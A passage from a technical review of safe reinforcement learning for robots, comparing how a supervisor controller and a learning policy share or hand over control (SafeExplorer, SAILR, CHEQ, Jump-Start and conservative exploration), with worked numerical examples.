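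Using one number to set both the supervisor's share of control and the strength of imitation can cause problems if the supervisor intervenes again late in training. Rosenstein and Barto also tested a human supervisor, who used a mouse to correct a simulated robot arm inserting a peg. They found that late corrections could quickly undo what the learner had gained from reward, and they were looking for ways to weaken the imitation without weakening the supervisor's control of the robot.

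Imitation can also conflict with what the blend requires. In the cart-pole example, the learner has to push right to cancel the supervisor's push, while an imitation term would train it to push left. A milder conflict occurs whenever the learner has to overshoot to make up for the supervisor's share.

A more selective approach is to imitate only when imitation and reward point in different directions. Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Behavior Prior Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the update that the critic recommends and the update that imitation recommends, then measure the angle $\phi$ between them. The imitation term gets the weight

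$$\mu \cdot \max(0,\ 1 - m - \cos\phi),$$

where $m$ is a small margin. If the margin is 0.1, say, two updates in nearly the same direction ($\cos\phi = 0.95$) give a weight of zero. Updates at right angles give $0.9\mu$, and opposite ones $1.9\mu$. The reasoning is that adding two similar updates would make the step too large, while a disagreement suggests that the critic may be wrong. The factor $\mu$ starts at 1 and shrinks by 3 percent every 20,000 steps, which leaves about 5 percent of it after 2 million steps.

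The "expert" in Gao and colleagues' method is a generative network trained on the learner's own replay buffer, not a supervisor. It proposes ten commands for each state, and the learner imitates the one that the critic rates highest. On eight simulated tasks, the method's average score after 2 million steps was 26 percent higher than that of TD3, the standard algorithm it extends. Gao and colleagues didn't measure safety.

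With a real supervisor, the weighting could backfire. Early in training, a disagreement between the critic and the supervisor probably means that the critic is wrong. Later, it may mean that the learner has found something better, and the method would then pull the learner most strongly toward the supervisor's behavior in the cases where the learner should depart from it. The steady decay of $\mu$ limits this effect, but a designer would have to match the decay to the learner's progress.

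### When a rescue counts as the learner's success

Under takeover, only one controller drives at each step, so the question of credit takes a different form. Suppose a walking robot stumbles, the supervisor takes over and prevents a fall, and the trial ends with a high return. An on-policy algorithm, which learns only from trials of the current policy, makes the commands in a successful trial more likely. If it attributes the whole trial to the learner, it also reinforces the commands that the supervisor chose.

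Importance sampling is the usual correction for data from another controller. It weights each step by the learner's probability of sending that command divided by the supervisor's. But the ratio is undefined if the supervisor always sends the same command in the same state, because there is no spread of probabilities to divide by.

Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues (2026), in *SafeExplorer*, leave the supervisor's steps out of the sum instead. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the set of states in which the learner drives, and $J$ the average return of the composite policy. Their theorem states that

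$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{t:\,s_t\in\mathcal{L}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\right)R\right],$$

where $R$ is the return of the whole trial and the average is over trials of the composite policy. In a 100-step trial with the supervisor in control for 20 steps, the sum has 80 terms, but $R$ still includes whatever happened during the other 20.

The proof starts from the probability of a trial, which is a product of factors, one for each command and one for each change of state. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The robot's mechanics and the supervisor's commands don't depend on the learner's weights, so differentiating the sum with respect to those weights removes their terms and leaves only the terms for the learner's own steps.

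The theorem requires the learner to choose its commands at random from a smooth distribution. It also requires either bounded rewards or finite trials. The supervisor must stay fixed while the learner trains, and whether it takes over must depend only on the robot's state, for example on whether the robot leans past a set limit. The theorem as stated does not cover a trigger that tests the learner's proposed command, such as SOOPER's.

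The formula is unbiased for the return of the composite policy. If a reckless step earns more than a careful one because the supervisor always prevents the fall, the formula correctly favours the reckless step. Daneshmand and colleagues bound the difference between the composite policy's return and the return the learner would earn without the supervisor. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is informative only if the learner alone would spend less than 1 percent of its discounted time outside the safe region.

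Recovery RL stores the command that the learner proposed during a takeover instead of the one the supervisor sent. If the proposals are drawn from the current policy, this adds noise but no bias to on-policy training. A proposal that never reaches the motors can't affect the return, so its term in the policy-gradient formula averages to zero. Daneshmand and colleagues' criticism that this practice causes bias therefore seems too strong.

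### How SafeExplorer performed

SafeExplorer builds this gradient into PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used on-policy algorithm. Its supervisor is a recovery policy that takes over when the robot's height and tilt differ too much from a normal upright posture. The permitted difference grows during training. Daneshmand and colleagues tested SafeExplorer on three simulated robots, with ten training runs each, and counted a fall whenever a loss of balance ended the trial.

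| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO alone | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction including the supervisor's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255-fold | 21.3-fold |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43-fold | 2.0-fold |
| Go1 (quadruped) | 17,458 | 830 | 21-fold | 2.8-fold |

The last column is the fairer comparison if the supervisor has to be trained for the purpose, because training the recovery policies also caused falls. The larger reductions apply if a recovery policy already exists. If a new one is trained and reused for several training runs, the reduction is somewhere in between. SafeExplorer's final scores matched or exceeded PPO's.

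Other methods also kept falls low in some cases. CPO, a standard method with a cost budget, had 838 falls on Ant, about as many as SafeExplorer, but its score was less than half of SafeExplorer's.

The unbiased gradient accounts for only part of these results. When Daneshmand and colleagues used it without their other changes, the simulated cheetah's score was the lowest of all the variants they tried. They attribute this to the critic, which had to estimate the value of states in the middle of a rescue. SafeExplorer therefore calculates that value from what happened. The robot earns no task reward during a rescue, so if the rescue succeeds after $n$ steps, the value at takeover is

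$$V(s_t) = \gamma^n\, V(s_{t+n}).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a 20-step rescue that ends in a state worth 50 makes the takeover state worth about 41. If the robot falls, the value is a penalty instead. The calculation is exact only if the robot and the supervisor both behave predictably. Using this calculation raised the cheetah's score to 3,870 in five runs, but the same version averaged 2,608 in a batch of ten runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

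SafeExplorer also trains the learner to imitate the supervisor, but only on rescues that succeeded. This filter mattered most on Ant, the hardest task, where the recovery policy completed only 70 to 91 percent of rescues in a separate test. All ten runs with the filter reached the target score, while no variant without it did so in more than two of ten runs. The method's success on Ant therefore depended largely on the imitation term, which adds some bias and isn't covered by the theorem.

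A filter can't make up for a supervisor that fails too often. On another simulated walker, poor recovery policies led to about three times as many falls as training with no supervisor. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend checking how often a recovery policy succeeds before using it.

### Ending the episode at a takeover

Another solution is to end the learner's record of the trial when the supervisor takes over. The supervisor still rescues the robot, but the algorithm doesn't train the learner on the rescue. Instead, it assigns a final value to the point where the learner lost control, and that value determines how strongly the learner avoids takeovers.

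Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, give the learner a reward of −1 when the supervisor takes over. Their method, SAILR, estimates how likely the robot is to fail after the proposed command and after the supervisor's, assuming the supervisor controls the robot from then on. The supervisor takes over if the proposed command is riskier by more than a threshold. All other rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a takeover is the worst outcome for the learner. This turns a problem with a safety constraint into one without, so any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train the learner.

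Wagener and colleagues prove a guarantee for the learner driving alone after training. Let $\hat\pi$ be a learner whose return in this modified problem is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. Then

$$V(\pi^*)-V(\hat\pi)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,P+\varepsilon, \qquad C(\hat\pi)\le C(\pi_S)+\varepsilon.$$

Here $V$ is the return, $C$ is the discounted probability of failure, $\pi_S$ is the supervisor, $\pi^*$ is any comparison policy, and $P$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ would trigger a takeover. The supervisor has to be safe only from the usual starting states.

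The first inequality bounds how much return the learner can lose to caution. With $\gamma = 0.99$, returns can be at most 100. If the best policy would trigger a takeover in 1 percent of trials, the learner may lose up to 2 points. At 50 percent the bound is 100, which is uninformative because it equals the maximum return. Wendl and colleagues object that SAILR's guarantee of a good final policy requires takeovers to disappear during training, and that the theory gives no conditions under which they do.

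The second inequality guarantees that the learner is nearly as safe as its supervisor only if $\varepsilon$ is very small. A learner that falls 1 point short of the best possible return, out of 100, has $\varepsilon = 1$. The inequality then guarantees nothing about safety, because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. There is also no guarantee of how close a neural network is to the best policy. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. Wagener and colleagues report that, in simulated robot tasks, SAILR had only a small fraction as many unsafe training trials as standard methods, and that the learner could afterwards drive safely without takeovers.

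As Wagener and colleagues describe SAILR, the steps after a takeover never enter the learner's training data. This contradicts Daneshmand and colleagues' argument that SAILR still trains on a mixture of two controllers' data without correcting for it. SAILR's drawback is that the learner solves a different problem, in which every takeover counts as a disaster.

SOOPER's planning step also ends the simulated trial at a takeover, but the final value is the return the supervisor would earn from that point on. Since the model of the robot is uncertain, Wendl and colleagues define this as the lowest return under any model consistent with the data. They criticise earlier methods, including SAILR, for leaving the designer to choose the final value.

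Suppose a robot can take a slow route that never triggers a takeover and earns 45. A shortcut earns 60, but half the time the supervisor takes over at the start and earns 40. Leaving discounting aside, the two methods value the shortcut as follows:

$$\text{SAILR: } \tfrac12(60)+\tfrac12(-1)=29.5, \qquad \text{SOOPER: } \tfrac12(60)+\tfrac12(40)=50.$$

SAILR's learner takes the slow route, while SOOPER's learner takes the shortcut. If one plausible model predicted that the supervisor would earn only 20, SOOPER's learner would value the shortcut at 40 and take the slow route until more data ruled that model out.

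SOOPER's valuation is more accurate if the supervisor stays on the robot after training, because the shortcut then earns 50 on average. If the engineers plan to remove the supervisor, nothing will take over on the shortcut, but the learner will at least have learned from SAILR's penalty to avoid it.

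## Schedules for shifting control to the learner

A handover schedule sets how the supervisor passes control to the learner during training. In blending, it lowers the supervisor weight $k$; in takeover, it makes the supervisor intervene less readily. Passing control too early lets an incompetent learner drive the robot, while passing it too late gives the learner little practice with its own commands. Schedules differ mainly in the evidence they use, and the simplest use only the number of trials so far.

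### Fixed decay

For the simulated lunar lander, Zhang and colleagues cut $k$ by 6 percent every four episodes. After $n$ episodes,

$$k = 0.94^{\lfloor n/4 \rfloor}.$$

This schedule halves the supervisor weight about every 45 episodes. The weight falls below 0.47 after 52 episodes and below 1 percent after 300 episodes. The pendulum schedule cuts $k$ by 10 percent every five episodes, which takes it below 1 percent after 220 episodes.

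Percentage cuts shift control fastest at the beginning, when the learner is weakest. After 52 episodes, the percentage schedule has given the learner more than half of the command, while a straight-line schedule that also ended after 300 episodes would still have $k$ at 0.83. For about half of the percentage schedule, $k$ is below 0.1 and the supervisor can do little.

A timetable doesn't depend on an estimate that could be wrong, and the engineers know in advance when the supervisor will be gone. Its weakness is that $k$ keeps falling even if the learner has learned nothing. A faulty sensor could spoil the data from episode 20 onward, and the learner would still have most of the control by episode 52. Something similar happened in one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, without the extra network they use to smooth each change of weight. Scores dropped sharply once $k$ was below 0.47, but $k$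 kept falling on schedule.

Rana and colleagues criticize their earlier method, Multiplicative Controller Fusion, on related grounds. It also shifts control on a schedule, which they say is tedious to tune. After the schedule ends, the supervisor has no influence, even though the learner is still exploring unfamiliar parts of the task.

That second problem doesn't arise if the supervisor stays active permanently. In SafeExplorer, Daneshmand and colleagues use a schedule that only widens the range of postures in which the learner may control the robot, and the recovery policy remains in place afterwards. If the schedule widens the range too quickly, the learner can still enter states it can't handle, but the recovery policy will at least try to return the robot to safety.

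### Waiting for a target score

Zhang and colleagues also describe a schedule that cuts $k$, for example by 4 percent, only after the robot has reached a target score for one or more rounds of training. The experiments for which they report a schedule used fixed decay instead, so there is little evidence on how well this one works.

Its difficulty is that the score belongs to the composite policy. Suppose the supervisor scores 100, and the score drops with the square of the error in the command. An untrained learner, driving alone, would lose all 100 points. In the blend its error shrinks by a factor of $1-k$, so the composite policy loses

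$$100\,(1-k)^2$$

points. At $k = 0.9$ that is 1 point, and at $k = 0.5$ it is 25. With a target of 90, a learner that never improves at all would still pass ten times in a row, and $k$ would fall to 0.66 before the score dropped below the target and the cuts stopped.

So the test is almost useless at the start and becomes informative only as the supervisor's share of control shrinks. It is still better than a timetable, because in this example it does stop the handover. But Zhang and colleagues' schedule never raises $k$ again, so a learner that gets worse after a cut in $k$ keeps the control it has gained.

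A target above the supervisor's own score causes the opposite problem. At $k = 1$ the learner has no influence on the robot, so it can't raise the score, but the score has to rise before the learner gets any influence. The supervisor may still reach the target by chance. The weak lander supervisor averaged about 100 points but scored above 200 in 30 of its 300 episodes, so it would meet a single-episode target of 200 in about one attempt in ten, regardless of what the learner had learned.

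Testing the learner on its own would show much better whether it is ready for more control, but it would expose the robot to the failures the supervisor is there to prevent. A compromise would be to run a few trials at the next lower value of $k$ before adopting it, which limits the risk to one step of the schedule at a time.

### Counting visits

A learner may drive well along a path it has followed hundreds of times and badly everywhere else. Both schedules described so far use one value of $k$ for the whole state space, so they cannot account for this difference. Rosenstein and Barto gave each region of the state space its own weight, based on how often the robot had been there.

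Rosenstein and Barto's program divides the state space into overlapping tiles and keeps a number for each. At the end of every trial, it adds a small amount to the tiles the robot passed through. The learner's share of control in a state is the sum of the numbers for the tiles that cover it, up to a maximum of 1, so the supervisor has full control wherever the robot has never been. All the numbers also shrink steadily, by a factor of 0.999, so autonomy, in their words, "leaked away" from regions the robot rarely visited.

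The arithmetic shows how this favours the supervisor off the beaten track. Suppose the program applies the factor once per trial, and a visit adds 0.01 to the learner's share. If the robot visits a region once every $m$ trials, the learner's share there levels off at

$$\frac{0.01}{1-0.999^{m}}.$$

The learner eventually gets full control with a visit every ten trials, but with a visit every 50 trials its share never rises above about 0.2, and $k$ stays at 0.8 or more.

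This is a sensible default, and unlike the schedules above it returns control automatically. But a learner can visit a state many times and still perform badly there, as Rosenstein and Barto found on a real robot arm. To get results within 120 trials, they sped up the handover by increasing the amount added per visit. The learner initially commanded zero velocity in every state, so as its share of control grew, the blended commands slowed the arm down and it spent longer holding itself up against gravity. Performance got worse for the first 10 to 20 trials, even though the learner had by then visited the states along the path many times.

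Diluting the supervisor's commands with zeros only slowed the robot here, but doing the same to a drone's thrust could cause a crash. A count also can't detect that a familiar place has changed. If someone wets the floor, the count for each tile stays the same.

Counting visits to each tile becomes impractical as the number of state variables grows, as does testing a supervisor in every state. Tiles 25 degrees wide easily covered the simulated arm's two joint angles, but a drone's state has more variables, so nearly all of its tiles would stay unvisited.

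### Measuring uncertainty

Neural networks do not need tiles, because they generalise from one state to similar ones. Several methods therefore set $k$ from a measure of how uncertain the learner's networks are.

Cheng and colleagues use the critic's error. They took the idea from a branch of adaptive control in which several controllers, each built on a different model of the machine, share control according to how well their models fit. Their learner has no model of the machine, only a critic that predicts future reward, so they give the supervisor more weight when those predictions turn out badly:

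$$\lambda = \lambda_{\max}\left(1-e^{-C|\delta|}\right), \qquad k = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

$\delta$ is the critic's error, and the designer chooses $\lambda_{\max}$ and $C$. With $\lambda_{\max} = 7$ and $C = 0.02$, an error of 10 gives $k = 0.56$, an error of 50 gives $k = 0.82$, and $k$ stays below 0.875 however large the error is.

The rule uses the previous step's error because the current step's error isn't available until the robot reaches the next state. Cheng and colleagues consider this reasonable because consecutive states are usually close together. A vehicle that drives onto ice is an exception, since for one step the weighting between controller and learner still reflects the dry road.

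A small error also doesn't mean that the learner performs well. If the critic correctly predicts that the learner is about to crash, the error is zero and the learner keeps full control. The rule can also give an untrained learner control at the start of training. If the only reward comes at the end of the task and the untrained critic values every state near 0, the error is approximately $0 + \gamma \cdot 0 - 0 = 0$.

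CHEQ, the method that Cramer and colleagues tested on a simulated race car, uses disagreement instead. It trains five critics on slightly different data: each new record goes to each critic with a probability of 80 percent. At every step the program computes the standard deviation $u$ of their five estimates for the learner's proposed command. Written in terms of the supervisor weight, the rule is

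$$k = \begin{cases} 0 & u < 0.03,\\[2pt] 0.8\cdot\dfrac{u-0.03}{0.12} & 0.03 \le u \le 0.15,\\[6pt] 0.8 & u > 0.15.\end{cases}$$

For example, estimates of 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 have a standard deviation of 0.14, which gives $k = 0.74$. If the estimates lie half as far apart, the standard deviation is 0.07 and $k$ drops to 0.27. The new weight applies from the next step.

For the first 5,000 steps, the rule is off and the supervisor still determines most of the command. This is probably wise, since untrained critics may all output values near zero and so appear to agree.

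The two limits, 0.03 and 0.15, are in units of return, so multiplying all rewards by ten would multiply $u$ by ten and make the limits useless. Cramer and colleagues chose them by looking at the range of $u$ in one training run. They report that the results don't depend strongly on the exact values. That first run is harmless in a simulator, but on a real robot it would need some other protection.

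Bayesian Controller Fusion, a later method by Rana and colleagues, relies on disagreement among policies rather than critics. One advantage is that each part of the command gets its own weight, so the learner could steer while the supervisor brakes. But policies can disagree when none of them is wrong. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the spread is large even though all of them would get past.

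The reverse error, a low $u$ in an unsafe state, is more dangerous. Networks with the same design, trained on much the same data, can make the same mistake in an unfamiliar state. In CHEQ, any two critics share about 80 percent of their data. They may all extrapolate from a dry bend to an icy one and agree closely on a value that is far too high. They may also agree, correctly, that the car is about to leave the track, and $u$ would still be low because it depends only on the spread of the estimates, not on how high or low they are. A takeover trigger that forecasts failure would catch this second case.

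### Fixed and adaptive weights on a simulated race track

Cramer and colleagues compared these approaches in the racing simulation. The car receives a reward for speed along the track and a penalty for leaving it, which counts as a failure and ends the trial. They trained each method ten times on the same track, with different random seeds, for 1.5 million steps. The supervisor never failed but drove slowly.

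Without a supervisor, soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm, learned to drive fast but often left the track throughout training. REDQ, a related algorithm with several critics, makes 20 training updates for every step the car takes. It also had no supervisor, but it failed far less often than SAC.

Fixed weights forced a choice between safety and speed. Cramer and colleagues combined SAC with the supervisor at $k = 0.5$ and $k = 0.3$. Both versions had fewer failures than SAC alone but ended with lower returns. At $k = 0.5$ the car may even have failed less often than under the basic version of CHEQ, but its final return was much lower, as one would expect when a cautious supervisor always supplies half of the command.

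CHEQ largely removed the need for that choice. Its basic version trains as often as SAC, but it learned faster, failed less and reached a comparable final return. The version that trains as often as REDQ had the highest return and the fewest failures of all the methods, averaging fewer than 20 per training run. That is excellent for a simulation, but running off the track 20 times would still be too much for most real cars.

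Basic CHEQ matched the two earlier adaptive methods, Cheng and colleagues' and Bayesian Controller Fusion, in return and learning speed, but it failed less often. This was largely because the earlier methods trained stably only with settings that gave the learner nearly all of the control from early on. The best setting for Bayesian Controller Fusion fixed the supervisor's standard deviation at 6. Even if the learner's standard deviation is as large as 1, the supervisor's weight is then only $1/(1+36)$, or about 3 percent.

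CHEQ also gives the learner's networks $k$, the learner's share of control, as an input, and an appendix helps to separate the effect of this input from that of the weighting rule. When Cramer and colleagues added the input to Cheng and colleagues' method and kept that method's weighting rule, it scored higher, trained more stably, failed less and could work with a much wider range of weights. Bayesian Controller Fusion gained less from the input, with about the same return but fewer failures. CHEQ still did best overall, but part of its lead evidently comes from giving the learner $k$, whichever rule sets it.

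Cramer and colleagues tested CHEQ with its supervisor still connected, so the final returns are those of the composite policy and don't show how the learner would drive alone. In basic CHEQ, $k$ was spread almost evenly over its range at first and then moved toward 0, but the supervisor still stepped in occasionally late in training. Lowering the upper limit on $u$, which brings the supervisor in sooner, led to fewer failures but slightly lower returns, so the adaptive rule doesn't entirely remove the trade-off.

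### Handing over partway through each trial

Control can also pass from the supervisor to the learner within a trial. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), the supervisor acts for the first $h$ steps and the learner acts for the rest. At first $h$ covers the whole trial. It shrinks each time the two controllers together reach a target score, so the learner practises the end of the task first and works backward. A second version picks $h$ at random for every trial.

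Schedules that hand over the last steps first are meant to speed up learning. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two possible commands at each, a single wrong command ruins the trial, and the only reward comes at the end. A learner choosing at random succeeds once in $2^{20}$ trials, or about once in a million. If the supervisor handles the first 19 steps, the learner has only one choice to make and finds the right command in two trials on average. It can then learn step 19, already knowing step 20, and so on back to the first step, so the whole task takes about 40 trials.

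The supervisor doesn't have to be reliable for this to work. If it reached the right state only one time in five, each step would take about ten trials and the whole task about 200. Uchendu and colleagues' theorem generalizes this idea to any supervisor that visits the states the best policy visits, at least a certain fraction as often, even if its commands in those states are poor. For problems with finitely many states, the amount of data needed grows at most with the fifth power of the task's length. Doubling the length multiplies the data needed by up to 32, whereas random search in the example would go from a million trials to a trillion. Some more sophisticated exploration methods also avoid this exponential growth without a supervisor, but they need estimates of uncertainty that are hard to get from neural networks.

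*Rocket Landing Control with Random Annealing Jump Start Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which builds on the method, restates this point by describing the supervisor as replacing the task's normal starting states with easier ones.

The effect was large in simulation when the supervisor was weak. In one task, a robot arm used camera images to lift any object from a table. A supervisor trained to copy 20 demonstrations succeeded 19 percent of the time. A standard algorithm that began with the same 20 demonstrations in its replay buffer never succeeded, but it reached 91 percent when the supervisor controlled the first part of each trial. With 200 demonstrations or more, the standard algorithm did about as well without the supervisor. Choosing $h$ at random gave nearly the same final results as shrinking it gradually, although learning was slower at first. Uchendu and colleagues conclude that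 most of the benefit comes from the states the supervisor reaches, rather than from the order in which the learner practises them.

These schedules don't protect the robot during the learner's part of the trial, because the supervisor never takes back control after step $h$. A supervisor might fly a drone to its landing pad and then leave the landing, the most dangerous part, to an untrained network. Early in training the learner has control only briefly, which limits the risk, but a drone one metre above the ground can crash in that time. The random version is riskier because, from the start of training, it leaves the learner in control for most of some trials.

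As described above, reaching the target score is weak evidence of the learner's ability when the supervisor drives almost to the end of the trial. A bad supervisor can also make learning slower than it would be with random exploration. Uchendu and colleagues give the example of a supervisor that stands still in a maze, so the learner makes little progress until $h$ is close to zero.

For added protection, a designer could let a trigger return control to the existing controller while the learner is acting. Daneshmand and colleagues' policy gradient includes only the learner's own steps, and it covers the Jump-Start arrangement as a special case.

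### Paying for trials with past performance

Work on conservative exploration treats the supervisor's good results as savings. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require the total expected return to stay above a set share of what the supervisor would have earned. After every episode $N$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} V(\pi_j) \ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,N\,V(\pi_S),$$

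where $\pi_j$ is the policy used in episode $j$, $V$ is its expected return, $\pi_S$ is the supervisor and $\alpha$ is the share the designer is willing to give up.

If the supervisor's return is 100 per episode and the floor is 95 percent of that, each episode it controls adds 5 to the surplus. A trial that returns 0 falls 95 short of the floor, so it takes 19 supervisor episodes to offset. A trial that returns 80 takes only three. With a 99 percent floor, the trial that returns 0 would take 99 supervisor episodes to offset.

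Before each episode, the program has to decide whether to let the learner take control. It builds a model of the task from all the data so far, including the supervisor's, and finds the policy that would be best if the uncertain parts of the model turned out well. It then calculates how much reward this policy would collect if they turned out badly. If the reward already collected above the required minimum would make up for any shortfall in that case, the new policy controls the next episode. Otherwise the supervisor does. More data narrow the gap between the two estimates, so control shifts to the learner. Garcelon and colleagues prove that the time spent under the supervisor grows no faster than roughly the square root of the total time, and only logarithmically when the task consists of separate episodes of fixed length.

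The main experiment simulated stock ordering rather than a robot. The program first copied the existing ordering rule, then alternated between it and new policies, and finally behaved like an ordinary learning algorithm. It never fell below the floor, while the ordinary algorithm did so during much of the first 15,000 steps.

This rule is reasonable for a shop, where a good month can make up for a bad one. It is much less clear that past good returns can make up for a broken robot. After 1,000 supervisor episodes, the savings in the example are 5,000, so the rule permits 52 trials in a row that return 0, even if every one of them is a crash.

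Relying on the savings also assumes that the supervisor can go back to earning 100 afterwards, which is impossible if exploration has broken the robot's arm. Garcelon and colleagues' proof for continuous operation requires that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other, and their bound grows with the longest time this can take. If the robot can enter a permanently broken state, that time is infinite. In their version with separate episodes, every episode starts from the same undamaged state. Garcelon and colleagues also warn of a milder problem. Exploration can lead to states from which even the supervisor has trouble performing well, so putting it back in charge may not rebuild the savings immediately.

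Including the cost of repairs in the return helps a little. If a crash counted as −1,000, it would take 219 supervisor episodes to offset one. That trade may be acceptable when a crash breaks a cheap gripper, but not when it injures a bystander. Daneshmand and colleagues reject the trade for walking robots and treat falls as something to minimise.

*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) applies the floor to every episode separately. Surplus return from earlier episodes can't offset a bad one, so the policy with an expected return of 0 could never take control. But the floor still applies to an average, so like a cost budget, it allows rare catastrophic failures. A policy that earns 100 in 95 percent of episodes and wrecks the robot for a return of 0 in the other 5 percent has an expected return of 95, which meets the floor in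 every episode.

*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2023) points out that this kind of rule constrains the learning process, whereas a basic cost budget constrains the final policy. Constraining the learning process is right for a robot in training, but the constraint should apply to damage rather than return.

### The six schedules compared

The schedules also differ in whether the supervisor can regain control, which matters most when the learner gets worse or its surroundings change.

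| Schedule | Rule | Evidence it acts on | Can control return to the supervisor? | A case that defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed decay | Cut $k$ by a set percentage every few episodes | Number of episodes | No | The learner has stopped improving |
| Target score | Cut $k$ when the score reaches a target | Score of the composite policy | No, in Zhang and colleagues' version | The supervisor earns the score while the learner is still useless |
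| Familiarity | Lower $k$ in regions the robot visits often | Number of visits | Yes, where visits are rare | A familiar state that the learner handles badly |
| Uncertainty | Raise $k$ when predictions are wrong or networks disagree | Critic error, or spread of critics or policies | Yes, usually within a step | Networks that agree on a wrong value |
| Handover in time | The supervisor drives the first $h$ steps, and $h$ shrinks | Score of both controllers together, or chance | Not within a trial | Danger in the learner's part of the trial |
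| Performance budget | The learner drives if total expected return stays above a floor | Estimated returns so far and for the next trial | Yes, at the next episode | Damage that later returns can't undo |

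## What can go wrong during and after the handover

Lowering $k$ changes the robot's command at once, even if neither controller has changed. When $k$ drops to $k'$, the new command minus the old one is

$$\big[k'a_S+(1-k')\,a_L\big]-\big[k\,a_S+(1-k)\,a_L\big]=(k-k')(a_L-a_S).$$

When $k$ is cut, the robot's command jumps toward the learner's by the size of the cut times the gap between the supervisor's and learner's commands. For example, if the supervisor sends 0, the learner sends 1, and $k$ falls from 0.5 to 0.47, the robot's command jumps from 0.5 to 0.53.

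### Training a replacement before each cut

The learner can cancel the jump if its own output changes at the same moment. Let $a_L'$ be the new output. The robot's command stays the same if

$$k'a_S+(1-k')\,a_L'=k\,a_S+(1-k)\,a_L,$$

which gives

$$a_L'=a_S+\frac{1-k}{1-k'}\,(a_L-a_S).$$

In the example, the learner would have to send $0.5/0.53$, or about 0.943, instead of 1.

Zhang and colleagues prepare for this change with a second network, the pioneer, which starts as a copy of the learner. The program stores the states and commands from episodes with high scores. For each stored state, it calculates the command that the supervisor and the pioneer would produce together at the next value of $k$. It then adjusts the pioneer to bring this combined command closer to the one the robot received. When $k$ drops, the pioneer replaces the learner.

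They compared training with and without the pioneer on the simulated lunar lander, using the good supervisor and the 6 percent cuts. Without the pioneer, scores dropped sharply once $k$ was below 0.47, then improved through the rest of training. With it, scores mostly stayed above 200, though there were still some crashes.

The jump in the command probably doesn't explain the whole drop. If commands run from −1 to 1, cutting the supervisor's share from 0.5 to 0.47 changes the command by at most 0.06, and earlier cuts on this schedule were larger. More likely, the supervisor's share had become too small to make up for the learner's mistakes. The pioneer could help with that too, because it copies commands only from good episodes. Training a pioneer on all recent episodes, good and bad, could separate the two effects.

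The pioneer matches the old commands only in states similar to the stored ones. Elsewhere its output is a guess, and the supervisor has less influence than before to correct it. The pioneer also preserves commands without improving them, so any improvement has to come from the training between cuts. If the pioneer worked perfectly from $k = 0.5$ down to 0 in the example, and the learner learned nothing else, the learner would end up sending 0.5, the same command the robot received at the start.

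The method also depends on $k$ only falling. If $k$ rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the learner would have to send 2.5 to keep the command at 0.5, which is impossible if its limit is 1. Schedules based on uncertainty can raise $k$ at any step, so this compensation isn't reliable with them.

CHEQ instead gives the learner $k$ as an input, but the learner still has to practise at each new value. In *CHEQ-ing the Box*, Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025) used this method to train a real robot arm to polish a curved workpiece. They report that the return dropped each time the learner began to work with a larger share of control, then recovered with practice.

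### A learner that sends zeros

An untrained network often produces commands close to zero. In a blend, the robot then receives only $k\,a_S$, a weakened version of the supervisor's command. If the command is a speed, a movement takes $1/k$ times as long, or 25 percent longer at $k = 0.8$.

This is why Rosenstein and Barto's real robot arm got worse in its first 10 to 20 trials. After 60 trials, however, it performed significantly better than under the supervisor alone, on average over five runs.

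Whether zeros do harm depends on what a zero means. In residual learning, a zero leaves the supervisor's command unchanged. But if the command is a drone's total thrust, zero means the propellers produce no lift. At $k = 0.9$, a hovering drone would get 90 percent of the thrust it needs and sink half a metre in the first second, unless the supervisor increased its command in response. One remedy is to measure thrust relative to hovering, so that a zero from the learner means "hover". Another is to keep $k$ at 1 until the learner has copied the supervisor reasonably well.

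### Weights that fluctuate

In the polishing study, the composite policy chose where the arm should move next and how stiffly it should hold that position. Early in training, the supervisor weight changed a lot from one step to the next, so the stiffness did too. This was harmless in simulation, but on the real arm it made the polishing tool chatter.

For example, suppose the supervisor outputs a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre and the learner outputs 1,500. At $k = 0.8$ the blend is 700, and at $k = 0.4$ it is 1,100. If the tool is 5 millimetres from its target position, the force changes from 3.5 to 5.5 newtons, although neither controller's output has changed. Cramer and colleagues note that the chatter also added noise to the force sensor. Since the learner uses those force readings, the noise may have made its uncertainty estimates less steady.

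They solved the problem by basing the weight on the average uncertainty over ten time steps. They also set more cautious uncertainty limits, which kept the learner's share lower and slowed the handover.

Averaging delays the supervisor's response. If the uncertainty jumps from the level that gives the learner full control to the level that gives the supervisor its maximum share, the average takes ten steps to reach the new level. That is half a second at the arm's maximum control rate of 20 steps per second. In that time, a polishing tool moving at 5 centimetres per second covers 2.5 centimetres, while a car at 20 metres per second would cover 10 metres. A fast robot may therefore need a separate emergency trigger that bypasses the average.

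### Switching between two stable controllers

A takeover system can become unstable even if both of its controllers are stable. Consider a mass that a controller pulls toward a target like a spring:

$$\ddot{x}=-Kx-0.1\,\dot{x}.$$

The supervisor uses a stiff spring, $K = 4$, and the learner uses a soft one, $K = 1$. Because of the friction term, the mass settles at the target under either controller alone.

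Suppose the supervisor takes over each time the mass reaches its farthest point from the target, and returns control when the mass gets back to the target. The stiff spring pulls the mass in at high speed, and the soft one then lets it travel far out on the other side. Each swing is about 78 percent wider than the last, and would be twice as wide without friction. The next swing follows about 2.3 seconds later.

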